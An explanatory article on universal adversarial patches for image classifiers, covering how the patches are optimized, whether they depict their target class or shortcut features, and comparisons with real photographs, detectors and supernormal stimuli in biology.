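# What universal adversarial patches depict: class imagery, textures and shortcut features

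## How a universal patch is made, and what it means for it to contain a feature

A universal adversarial patch is a small image that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the pictures it appears in, usually with a label the attacker chose. The best-known example is a sticker from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Placing it next to a banana on a table changes the classifier's answer from "banana" to "toaster".

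Software makes a universal patch by adjusting its pixels, often starting from random noise. Many finished patches look partly like the thing they target, even though nobody drew them. How a patch was made determines what this resemblance is evidence of.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. The classifiers in the patch experiments are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants called weights. Training runs labelled photographs through the network and shifts the weights a little at a time so that the right class scores higher.

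Most of this research uses photographs from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition version, which has 1,000 object categories, photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and exactly one correct label per picture. That label can be incomplete or wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the pictures that researchers use for testing and found objects from several ImageNet classes in 33.3% of them, a wrong original label on about 12%, and no ImageNet object in 3.8%. One picture labelled only "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt. If the training pictures are similar, a classifier can learn to treat such other objects as evidence for "mouse".

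The raw score for a class is its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, a toy classifier with logits of 5 for banana, 3 for toaster and 1 for teapot gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and just under 2%. If the banana logit drops to 1, the toaster probability rises to 79%, even though the toaster and teapot logits haven't changed.

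A patch can make a classifier output "toaster" by adding evidence for toasters or by reducing the evidence for other classes. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class, and notes that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. A toaster patch may therefore not consist mainly of toaster features.

### The objective, and one step of the search

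An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels, the reverse of training. The attacker computes the gradient of the target's score with respect to the pixels, which gives how fast the score would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This requires access to the network's internals, which researchers call whitebox access.

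Brown and colleagues look for the patch that solves

p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is a candidate patch, and p̂ is the finished one.
- x is a background picture, which the software draws at random from a set of images.
- l is a random location in that picture, and t is a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size.
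- A is the patch application operator. It applies t to the patch and then puts the result into x at location l, completely replacing the pixels underneath.
- ŷ is the target class, and Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the network gives it for the patched picture.
- E is the average over all the random draws of x, l and t, and "argmax over p" means the patch for which that average is highest.

Averaging the logarithm of the target's probability heavily penalises a patch that fails on some pictures. A patch that gives the target 99% on half the pictures and 0.1% on the other half averages about −3.5. One that gives it 30% on every picture averages about −1.2, which is much better. The search therefore favours patches that work moderately well on every picture over patches that work very well on only some.

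*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop used to make its published set of ten patches for testing classifiers. The process starts with a 50-by-50 square of random pixels, which covers about 5% of the picture. The software rotates the square by a random angle of up to 22.5 degrees, shifts it by a random amount and pastes it onto a background photograph. The network scores the result, and a loss function turns the scores into a single number measuring how far the answer is from the target class. The software then works backwards through the network, the shift and the rotation to find how each pixel of the patch affected that number. It adds up these gradients over 20 background photographs and three different networks, changes the patch slightly, and starts again with a new rotation and shift. Pintor and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds.

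In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which answer the classifier should give. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, and the software lowers the score of the correct class. An attack is universal if the same pattern works on most pictures, including pictures not used to make it.

The target class enters this loop only as a position in the network's list of outputs, the one whose score should go up, so nothing in the loop specifies what the target looks like. Pintor and colleagues left the target class out of the 20 backgrounds, so they made their "banana" patch without any photographs from the banana class. A stray banana in another picture would have made little difference, because the backgrounds only influence the gradients and no step copies pixels out of them. If the finished patch looks like a banana, the likeness came either from the network's weights, which training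 had fitted to about 1,280 photographs per class, or from a viewer who already knew the target class. The second possibility needs testing.

### Why averaging changes what the patch can hold

The averaging comes from expectation over transformation, a method Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues devised in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Ordinary adversarial images, which carry a faint pattern fitted to one photograph, tend to stop working when the camera angle or lighting changes. To prevent this, Athalye and colleagues applied fresh random transformations at each step of the search and optimized the average result. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern made this way, and a classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints. Making a pattern work across a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object.

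Athalye and colleagues averaged over views of one object, and Brown and colleagues also averaged over background pictures, which makes a patch universal.

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) compared small patches made with and without averaging. They first fitted a square of noise covering about 2% of the picture to one photograph and one position. It usually worked there, but moving it by one pixel restored the original answer with high confidence, and it failed on other photographs unless they also copied a wide border of the original picture around it. They then changed only one thing, drawing a random photograph and a random position at every step. On photographs not used in the search, the new patches gave the target class a probability of at least 90% in 83% of positions, on average.

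Suppose that brightening one pixel of the patch raises the toaster score on a photograph of a kitchen, because it extends an edge already there, but lowers the score on a photograph of a beach. Over many photographs, the resulting updates roughly cancel, and the pixel barely changes. If a change raises the toaster score a little on every background, the updates all go in the same direction and add up. The optimization therefore produces a pattern that counts as evidence for the target without help from its surroundings.

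Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, turned this idea into a measurement, using faint patterns that cover the whole picture. They ran a photograph, a pattern and the two combined through a network, then compared the logits of each separate input with those of the combination. With a universal pattern aimed at "sea lion", the combination's logits resembled the pattern's, and the photograph had almost no influence. When the pattern was fitted to one photograph, its own logits were nothing like the combination's, and it had its effect only together with that photograph. The main analysis follows a single photograph and a single target, and it uses faint overlays rather than patches. Still, the comparison gives a workable meaning to the claim that a patch "contains a feature", namely that the patch holds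 a pattern that raises the network's score for a class even when the surroundings change.

By that definition, a patch can contain a feature that people can't recognize. Averaging removes patterns that depend on one picture, but it can leave patterns that reliably go with a class and are still invisible or meaningless to people. These include non-robust features, whose link to the label can be reversed by a small change to the image. Averaging may still make a patch more legible. In feature visualization, which optimizes an image to activate a chosen part of a network, researchers randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image during optimization to suppress noise. A patch is transformed in much the same way while it is being made, which may suppress noise as a side effect.

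### Shortcuts

A pattern can also be recognizable without being part of the target class. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that answers "cow" whenever there is grass in the picture will do well on most cow photographs but fail on a cow at the beach. Grass here is a shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with a class in the training data but isn't part of what the class is. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the cow example but uses "shortcut" for the decision rule itself, one that scores well on standard tests and fails under different conditions.

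ImageNet classifiers rely on such cues. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found that a bird feeder is plainly visible in about 15% of the training pictures for "hummingbird", and that four different networks classified photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". The paper lists 322 such cues across 233 classes. These cues can appear in patches because the patch objective contains no term for what a hummingbird is. If red plastic raises the hummingbird score on every background more easily than feathers do, the search will produce red plastic.

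### Three questions to keep apart

Three questions about a patch each need their own kind of evidence: what people see in it, what inside the network responds to it, and which part of it causes the wrong answer. Seeing a toaster in a patch therefore doesn't establish that the toaster fooled the classifier.

Experts disagree about what these patches look like. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, wrote that the patch of Brown and colleagues "does not look like a real object". Karmon and colleagues thought that patches made by the same method resemble their target class to some extent. They could both be right, since a patch can have toaster-like parts without looking like a real toaster. But these specialists knew the target class, and a better test is to ask people who don't.

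Researchers can measure what responds to a patch inside the network. Many image networks turn a picture into a coarse grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that each describe one region, and then average the grid before scoring the classes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found that the vectors at the patch's position are unusually long, so they can dominate the average regardless of the rest of the picture. In the network they examined most closely, the effect grew from layer to layer. When they capped the length of the vectors, patches did less damage, which is good evidence that the long vectors are part of how the attack works. This doesn't show what the vectors represent, because a very long "toaster slot" vector would dominate the average just as much as a very long vector for some texture without a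 name.

The cause of the wrong answer is the hardest of the three to establish. Brown and colleagues believe their attack works because a network that must give a cluttered picture a single label has to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. This is plausible, but ImageNet's labels don't fit the explanation perfectly. Volkov and colleagues note that a label typically comes from the search query that found the picture, and often names something other than the dominant object.

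Karmon and colleagues tested the salience idea by computing which pixels, anywhere in a patched picture, would have to change to restore the correct answer. If the patch had captured all of the network's attention, most of those pixels should have been inside it. Often at least as many were outside, and for an "iPod" patch and a "tree frog" patch, most were. This counts against a simple version of the salience idea, but less than it might seem to, because the easiest way to correct an error may not involve changing what caused it. The patch did cause the error, since the network classified the picture correctly before the patch was added.

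To learn which part of a patch causes the misclassification, researchers have to change one part, keep the rest, and run the classifier again. If a toaster-like patch still makes the classifier output "toaster" after its slots are removed, the slots were not necessary, however clearly people could see them.

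## The toaster patch and the photograph of a toaster

In 2017, Brown and colleagues replaced their toaster patch with an ordinary picture of a toaster, and they also made patches that look like tie-dyed cloth. They wanted to know how strong the attack was and how well an attacker could hide it, so neither test isolates one part of the patch. But the first shows that a small picture of a toaster usually doesn't produce the answer "toaster", and the second suggests that a patch can work without a visible toaster.

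### Making and testing the patch

The famous patch is a disc of bright, swirling colour around a shiny, rounded box. People who know that the target class is "toaster" readily see one in it, though in a workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues wrote only that their patch "sometimes resembles the target class".

Brown and colleagues' published method does not include sampling photographs of toasters, and the only toaster picture they mention is the one they tested the patch against. BBC News' *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech* reported in January 2018 that the team had produced the pattern by sampling hundreds of such photographs, which would make its likeness to a toaster unremarkable. *craft_attack_patch.py*, a program for attacking a classifier of skin images, seems to descend from the team's code, since it still has a comment about toasters. It starts from a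 blank grey square.

Brown and colleagues worked with five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They optimized one patch against a single network and tested it on that network. They optimized another against all five and averaged its success across them. For the hardest test, they optimized a patch against four networks and tested it on the fifth. At each of a range of sizes, they pasted the patch at random positions onto 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the network classified the image as "toaster". With 400 images, the standard error on a success rate near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points.

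In a blog summary of Brown and colleagues' paper, Adrian Colyer read their success curves as showing that patches tested on the networks used to make them are already "very successful" at 10% of the picture's size. That is a lot of area compared with some other attacks. Brown and colleagues mention earlier work that fooled a classifier on most 32-by-32 pictures by changing a single pixel. In that attack, though, the pixel is chosen separately for each picture and any wrong answer counts as a success, while the toaster patch has to make the classifier answer "toaster" on pictures that weren't used to make the patch.

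The test on the fifth network matters most for working out what the patch contains. A patch that worked only on the network it was made for might be exploiting a quirk of that network's weights. If it also works on a network outside the search, it must use something the networks have in common, probably what they all learned from the same photographs. The test would be less demanding if the fifth network was VGG16 or VGG19, because these are versions of one design with different depths and the search would have included the other. Brown and colleagues also tried the patch on Demitasse, a phone app by another developer, where it had some effect but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

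In the banana demonstration, VGG16 gave a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook a 97% probability of "banana". With the printed sticker on the table, it gave "toaster" a 99% probability. VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make the sticker, so the demonstration shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but not whether it transfers to other networks. The sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright.

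One striking photograph can make a toaster patch seem more effective than it is. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, put a toaster patch made with a public implementation onto all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 55.04%, a large drop for a single patch, but the network still labelled more than half of the pictures correctly.

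### The photograph as a control

Brown and colleagues compared their optimized patches with an ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in at the same range of sizes and at random positions. "Toaster" is arguably a correct label for any image with a toaster pasted into it, so the patches might have succeeded only by adding one. The optimized patches were far more effective than the ordinary picture.

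This control used one picture of one class. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) ran a broader version on a ResNet-50. They took photographs from the target class, shrank each to a sixteenth of the area of the picture being patched, and pasted it in. The network gave the target class an average probability of 0.0024. An even spread over the 1,000 classes would give 0.001, so the photographs had almost no effect. With an average that low, the network could have given the target class a probability of 50% or more on at most about one patched picture in 200.

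Casper and colleagues also used crops from the middle of target-class photographs, which show less of the object but at a larger scale. The crops did slightly worse than the whole photographs, with an average of 0.0018, so the small size of the objects in the shrunken photographs probably doesn't explain their failure alone.

On a chart where Casper and colleagues compare seven kinds of optimized patch, photographs score near zero. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly at full size, but it almost never reports their class when they cover a sixteenth of another picture. For the optimized patches, Casper and colleagues kept only those that the network did *not* assign to the target class when the patch filled the whole view. The weakest of the seven patch types was their version of the method of Brown and colleagues, and results for every method varied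 a lot with the target class.

A classifier may therefore label something a toaster at one size but not at another. Casper and colleagues suspect that size affects one of their patches, which depicts a crane but targets "pufferfish". When the patch shrinks, the fine details that make it a crane may fade, leaving colours and patterning closer to a pufferfish's. This complicates the comparison between patch and photograph, because the optimization adjusts only the patch for the sizes at which the attacker will use it.

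### Why a small region needs strong evidence

Much of the photograph's failure follows from arithmetic. ResNet-50 averages a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors, each describing one region with 2,048 numbers, and computes every class's logit as a weighted sum of the averaged numbers. Since a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, the logit for class c is

z_c = b_c + (1/49) × Σ w_c · f_i

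where f_i is the description of region i, w_c holds the weights for the class, w_c · f_i is that region's evidence for the class, and b_c is a constant. Each region adds its own points to the total, and a region with a banana in it counts for no more than a region of bare table unless its points are higher.

In a hypothetical picture, a banana fills 10 of the 49 regions. If each of those 10 adds 1 to the banana logit after the division by 49, and every other logit is zero, the banana logit is 10 and softmax gives "banana" a probability of about 96%.

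A real toaster in the corner covers 3 regions, about a sixteenth of the picture. If its regions are as convincing as the banana's, each adds 1 to the toaster logit, so the logit is 3 and the probability of "toaster" is about 0.09%. The toaster scores lower than the banana because it covers fewer regions.

Each of the 3 regions would have to add 3.3 points to match the banana's logit. At 5 points each, the toaster logit reaches 15 and "toaster" gets a probability of 99.3%. In this example, a patch outscores the banana by providing about five times as much toaster evidence per region as an ordinary toaster does. Optimization can strengthen a patch's evidence until it is limited by the range of colours a pixel can take, whereas a photograph is fixed by what the camera recorded.

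The patch could also succeed by lowering the logits of the other classes. A universal patch would have to lower all of them, because the attacker doesn't know what else will be in the image. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering every other logit by 12 gives exactly the same probabilities as raising the toaster logit by 12. The two methods might still produce patches that look quite different.

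In a real network, each region's description also depends on its surroundings, so a patch can change the descriptions of regions it doesn't cover. But the example still fits Yu and colleagues' finding that patches produce unusually long feature vectors at their own position, and it explains why capping the length of those vectors helps.

Nguyen and colleagues built a second classifier, which finds the 20 training photographs whose averaged ResNet-50 description vectors point in the direction most similar to that of the input image's vector, and outputs their most common label. For a photograph of a hen with a toaster patch, it output "toaster". The patch had moved the average towards the averages of real toaster photographs, which suggests that the patch contains some of what the network extracts from real toasters.

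The hen is only one example, however, and across all the patched pictures this classifier was right more often than ResNet-50, at 59.30% against 55.04%. The overlap in features is real, but it is partly a result of the attack's objective, because the logits are computed from the same average and optimizing the attack is therefore close to moving that average towards toasters.

In *Adversarial Patch Detection*, a teaching notebook that runs a toaster patch through a classifier, "toaster" gets 98.35%, followed by "lighter" with 1.43%, "pencil sharpener" with 0.10% and "printer" with 0.03%. These are all manufactured devices, many of them boxy or shiny, as one would expect if the patch contained cues that toasters share with similar objects. The scores are for only one picture, so some of them may come from the background.

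### Salience, and a prediction about detectors

The toaster photograph's failure fits Brown and colleagues' explanation that a network trained to give one label picks out the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. It fits the arithmetic above equally well, in which the network adds up the evidence from all regions and outputs the class with the largest total, without picking out any item. "Salient" may just mean having a lot of evidence in a small space.

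The explanation can be tested on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label each box separately, so they aren't limited to one label per picture. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a detector to label a toaster patch "toaster" and still identify everything else correctly.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, pasted the toaster patch into a picture and ran Faster R-CNN, a detector that classifies roughly 20,000 candidate regions per picture. The detector still recognized all the real objects. This supports half of the prediction, but only weakly, because the patch was optimized against classifiers and may not transfer to a detector. Testing the other half requires a detector with a toaster class, which Pascal VOC, the dataset Liu and colleagues used for their main experiments, doesn't include among its 20 classes.

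They then optimized patches against the detectors themselves, and these patches kept the detectors from finding the other objects. With a 20-by-20-pixel "tv" patch in the corner, Faster R-CNN detected only a television in each of four example pictures, with a probability of 0.997 or more. Over the whole test set, its mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects, fell from 75.10% to 0.98%.

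The patch suppressed all other detections, even though a detector can report many objects at once and they don't have to compete for a single label. This doesn't necessarily refute the prediction, because Liu and colleagues optimized the patch to have that effect. During optimization, they labeled the patch as the only object in the picture, so detecting any real object counted as an error. A patch optimized only to look like a television might not have suppressed the other detections.

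Their result shows that a small patch can suppress objects elsewhere in a picture even when the network isn't limited to one answer. Single-label training therefore isn't necessary for that effect, though it may make the effect easier to produce. The gradient test by Karmon and colleagues is separate evidence against the simplest version of the salience idea.

### Hiding the toaster in tie-dye

Anyone looking at the original sticker could guess what it was for, so Brown and colleagues tried to disguise it. They added a second goal to the search: the patch should stay close to a picture of a tie-dye pattern. They also applied a mask in the shape of a peace sign. The program for skin images has the same option, and its code shows how the two goals combine. The software minimizes

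−log Pr(target) + α × ½‖p − d‖²

Here p is the patch, d is the picture it should resemble, ‖p − d‖² is the sum of squared differences between their pixels, and α sets how much weight the disguise gets. The search can use any pattern when α is zero, but it returns plain tie-dye when α is very large.

The disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness and still did well when they covered more of the picture, though to Colyer they looked "nothing like a toaster". This is one person's impression, but it is more useful than most casual impressions of patches because Colyer knew the target, and knowing what to look for helps people find a likeness.

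If other viewers also see no toaster in the disguised patch, the network doesn't need a visible toaster to output "toaster". The patch has to raise the network's toaster score through small departures from tie-dye, perhaps slight shifts of colour or edges that people take for part of the dye. The experiment can't distinguish hidden toaster parts, such as a faint slot or a hint of chrome in the swirls, from patterns that have nothing to do with how toasters look to people.

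The disguised patches had to be larger to work well. Any restriction on the pixels makes the search harder, even one unrelated to toasters, so this doesn't show that the visible toaster had contributed to the original patch's power. A fairer comparison would keep a second patch equally close to a different picture, one that leaves room for toaster features such as slots and chrome, and see whether it loses less power. Brown and colleagues had no reason to run that test, because they wanted a sticker that people would ignore. Later work with patches disguised as ordinary objects makes more progress on this question.

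### Supernormal stimuli

In biology, a supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved. Some birds, for instance, prefer artificial eggs to their own. The toaster patch appears to have the same effect on an image classifier, triggering the "toaster" label more strongly than a photograph of a toaster does.

The textbook case is the herring gull chick, which begs for food by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill. In 1950 the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at its end than at a parent's bill.

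Tinbergen's gull research is less tidy than its reputation suggests. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated and extended his experiments on the colour of the beak patch. In a companion paper, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reprinted, ten Cate compared the original data with Tinbergen's later accounts, found that the story had changed over the years, and considered whether Tinbergen's expectations were partly responsible. The journalist John Whitfield, whom Talpa quotes in *The red spot*, likened the study to "an anecdote that became slightly more legendary" with each telling.

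Those criticisms are about the beak patch. The problem with the striped rod is explaining why it works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that it matched the angle at which a newly hatched chick, crouching in the nest, first sees the bill. *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus*, a thesis on a related species, tested this and found little support for it. It found some evidence that the rod may instead appeal to a taste in food and not be an exaggerated parent, since the chicks preferred food items that shared the rod's redness, thinness or white stripes. The experiments couldn't settle the matter.

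Several researchers have applied the idea of supernormal stimuli to optimized images. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, argues that images made by feature visualization are superstimuli for a network, "simplified, off-distribution inputs" that activate it more than its training pictures do. The essay is about the origin of visual art and mentions the adversarial patch only in passing, as an example of a physical object designed in a related way. It still comes closer than the other works to treating patches as supernormal stimuli.

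Xiao and Kreiman (2019) made the claim measurable in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*. They call an image a super stimulus if it activates a unit of a network more than any of the 1,431,167 photographs in their copy of ImageNet. Their method, XDream, needs no gradients. An image generator turns lists of numbers into pictures, the software feeds 20 pictures to the network and records how strongly the chosen unit responds, and a genetic algorithm uses the scores to propose the next 20 lists. In one run of 500 rounds, an output unit of a network called CaffeNet reached an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best ImageNet photograph.

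They repeated this for 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, and found super stimuli for the vast majority. Like the toaster patch, these images tend to only partly resemble an object. For the "loudspeaker" unit, the best photograph shows a loudspeaker, while the optimized image has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but no realistic one.

XDream was designed for brains, where no gradients are available. Ponce and colleagues (2019) used it on neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and produced images that activated the neurons more strongly than a large set of natural pictures did. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) got a similar result by fitting a network to predict how neurons respond to pictures, optimizing images on that network, and showing those images to monkeys.

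The comparison is weaker in monkeys than in networks. Xiao and Kreiman point out that a typical recording session leaves time for 100 to 10,000 pictures. When they showed a network unit that many randomly chosen photographs, the best one fell well short of the best in the whole collection. So even if an image excites a neuron more than every photograph it was shown, some other photograph might excite it more.

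The same caution applies to *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which describes an image optimized for the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. The area's predicted activity was about four times as high for this image as for a colour portrait. But the prediction comes from a computer model of the brain, and the comparison is with a single portrait.

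### How far the analogy goes

If the toaster patch is a supernormal toaster, it should beat real toasters shown at the same size. Brown and colleagues' control and Casper and colleagues' baseline both support this for typical photographs, but neither group searched for the best photograph. One of the roughly 1,300 toasters in ImageNet's training set, perhaps a very shiny one cropped in the right place, might make a fairly good patch. Xiao and Kreiman did compare with the best available photograph, but only for images that fill the whole view. Someone could run the same comparison for patches by pasting in every training photograph of the class.

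The analogy also helps with the disagreement over whether the patch looks like a toaster. Gull chicks peck at a striped rod even though it doesn't look much like a gull, because a supernormal stimulus needs only the cues that trigger the response. By this analogy, we would expect the patch to have toaster-like parts without forming a coherent toaster.

Casper and colleagues prefer a comparison with mimicry. Some butterflies have wing spots that startle predators because they resemble eyes. The mimic octopus copies a sea snake's banding but not its shape, and a ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of the octopus as a sea snake. A mimic only has to pass for the original, but the toaster patch has to work better than a real toaster, since photographs of toasters failed at that size. In this respect the patch is closer to a supernormal stimulus like the gull's rod.

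The analogy is weakest when we ask which cue the patch exaggerates. The rod has only a few properties, such as length, thickness, colour and stripes, and an experimenter can vary them one at a time. A patch stored as 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 adjustable numbers, and the search changes all of them together. The result may partly exaggerate familiar features of toasters, such as chrome or slots. The rest may be a cue that nobody has identified. The tie-dye patches suggest that such cues, or well-hidden versions of the familiar ones, can produce much of the patch's effect.

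Even with the gull's rod, biologists can list its properties and still disagree about whether it stands for a bill or for food. Likewise, calling the patch a supernormal toaster describes how strong its effect is without settling what it depicts. To show that chrome is the exaggerated cue, for example, someone would have to vary only the chrome and find that the toaster score rises with more of it and falls with less.

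## Fourteen small patches that resemble their targets

The toaster patch covers only one class, but Karmon and colleagues made patches for 14. Each was a 42-by-42-pixel square in a 299-by-299 picture, or just under 2% of its area. Most of them worked, although Casper and colleagues' shrunken photographs had almost no effect at about three times that area. Many of the patches also looked like their targets.

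The network was Inception v3. Its last layers represent a picture as an 8-by-8 grid of regions, and the patch covers little more than one of them.

### One photograph or a hundred

For the noise fitted to a single photograph, Karmon and colleagues chose a place near a corner, so that it wouldn't cover the main object. The search maximizes

M(target) − M(source)

where M is the logit that the network gives a class for the patched picture, and the source is the class it reported before the patch went in. Brown and colleagues' objective contains only the target's probability. Here, lowering the original class is half of the goal, so some of the noise may work against "killer whale" and not for "baseball".

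The noise gave the target a probability of at least 90% in about 79% of the tested combinations of photograph, target and corner. It put the target first in 91% and removed the original answer in 98%. But the noise fails when it moves by a single pixel. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) reported the same sensitivity in *Local Gradients Smoothing* after running the attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Their 42-by-42-pixel squares, fitted to each photograph separately, cut Inception v3's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%.

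For the transferable patches, the software drew its random photographs from a set of 100 and stopped when the target had reached 90% in 30 consecutive steps. The original class now differs from step to step, so much of the effort to lower it should average out, and we expect the finished patch to consist mostly of evidence for the target.

### What the patches look like, and how often they work

Karmon and colleagues made two versions of every patch. One uses only valid pixel values, between 0 and 1, and the other can use any numbers. They compare the unrestricted version to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. An unrestricted patch can't be stored in an image file or printed as a sticker, so it can only be fed straight into the network as numbers.

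The researchers saw prominent features of the target in many of the patches, such as fur, eyes, beaks, and the overall shape of the object. Some patches looked to them like miniature versions of the class. The likeness was clearer in the patches with valid pixel values.

The unrestricted patches may look less like their targets because the search can raise a score by making a pattern extreme, so the pattern doesn't have to be as accurate. The way the patches were displayed could also explain the difference. Karmon and colleagues had to rescale each unrestricted patch's numbers into the valid range to display it, and a few enormous values would push the rest towards the same shade, which could hide a texture such as fur.

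They tested the patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs:

| Result | Valid pixel values | Unrestricted values |
|---|---|---|
| Target ranked first | 74.1% | 89% |
| Target given at least 90% | 28.3% | 43% |
| Original class no longer ranked first | 78.9% | 100% |

When a patch with valid pixel values changed the answer, the new answer was the target about 94% of the time, as we'd expect from a patch full of evidence for one class. The unrestricted patches always changed the answer, but in 11% of cases the new answer was a third class, so they seem to cause more disruption that doesn't favor the target.

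A patch probably works less well in a corner. The unrestricted patches gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 83% of all positions, against 43% in the corner. However, some of those positions cover the main object, which helps the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) measures success across a 112 by 112 grid of positions and also describes systematic hot and cold spots.

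Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, got comparable success rates with universal patches made by Brown and colleagues' method. With patches covering 2% of the picture and a threshold of 90%, a toaster patch succeeded against Inception v3 on 19.8% of photographs and a golf ball patch on 29.8%. The success of small patches therefore doesn't seem to depend on Karmon and colleagues' objective.

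### Baseballs and volcanoes

The average of 74.1% hides large differences between targets. Karmon and colleagues published a table of the average score that each of the 14 patches with valid pixel values obtained on photographs from 40 source classes. Averaging its columns gives these figures for five of the targets:

| Target | Average score | Lowest source class | Highest source class |
|---|---|---|---|
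| Baseball | 0.93 | 0.18 (academic gown) | 1.00 (hummingbird) |
| Tree frog | 0.81 | 0.00 (academic gown) | 0.98 (starfish) |
| iPod (without photographs of iPods) | 0.29 | 0.00 (academic gown, hatchet) | 0.91 (banana) |
| Monitor | 0.16 | 0.00 (academic gown, hatchet, mailbag) | 0.57 (hummingbird) |
| Volcano | 0.11 | 0.00 (academic gown, football helmet, hatchet) | 0.49 (wing) |

Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that classes with a global structure, such as volcanoes, are harder to fit into a small patch than classes with a local structure, such as baseballs. A few centimetres of red stitching on white leather are enough to identify a baseball, but recognising a volcano requires seeing its overall cone shape, because a small section of it looks like any other rock.

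The other targets mostly fit this pattern. The seven animals, which have distinctive fur, feathers or skin, each average between 0.57 and 0.81. The monitor and the iPod, which are largely blank rectangles, score poorly.

But the same ranking could come from size. Baseballs often appear small in photographs, so the network was trained on baseballs a few dozen pixels wide, whereas a volcano usually fills the frame. Competition between labels could also matter, since ImageNet has separate classes for televisions, laptops and desktop computers, and a patch full of screen features might split its score among them. Competition can't fully explain the ranking, though, because the tiger cat patch averages 0.65 despite competing with other cat classes.

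The data are also thin. There is one patch per target and, if the 40 source classes share the 100 test photographs, only two or three photographs per source class. The volcano result is odd. Either the search never met its own stopping rule, or the patch lost most of its effectiveness in the corners of new photographs. Making volcano and baseball patches at several sizes would help test whether the volcano patch is weak because a volcano needs room for its outline. If so, it should gain much more from extra area than the baseball patch does.

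### The gradient test

Karmon and colleagues found evidence against the salience explanation by repairing patched pictures and checking whether the repair fell mainly inside the patch. In one example, a patch made the network label a killer whale "baseball". They changed the whole picture, patch included, in small gradient steps until the network labeled it "killer whale" again, and added up the size of the gradients at each pixel. In another version of the test, they pushed the picture away from "baseball" without aiming for any other class.

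For the whale, a lot of the repair fell outside the patch, much of it along the whale's body. For a sports car that the network labelled "iPod" with 98% probability, the repair strengthened the front of the car and barely changed the patch.

Karmon and colleagues then ran the test on 2,800 pictures, made by putting each of the 28 patches on each of the 100 test photographs. In every map of changes, they found the most active 42-by-42 square, measured by either its largest value or the sum of its values, and checked whether it overlapped the patch. It did so in less than 1% of pictures for six of the eight combinations of patch version, repair method and measure. The other two combinations, which both used the sum and patches with valid pixel values, had overlap in 5.2% and 5.4% of pictures. They concluded that the patches are often stealthy, and that the network's own gradients don't identify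 them as the source of the error.

For comparison with these percentages, a square placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the patches usually attracted less activity than a random spot would. This is less surprising given that photographers tend to put objects near the middle, which is why Karmon and colleagues chose corners. The useful comparison would be with the same corner in the same photographs without a patch, but they don't give it.

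### What a gradient can miss

Because a gradient describes only slight changes, it can be zero for something that fully determined the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the output is 1 entirely because of x, but the gradient is zero because a slight change in x doesn't change the output.

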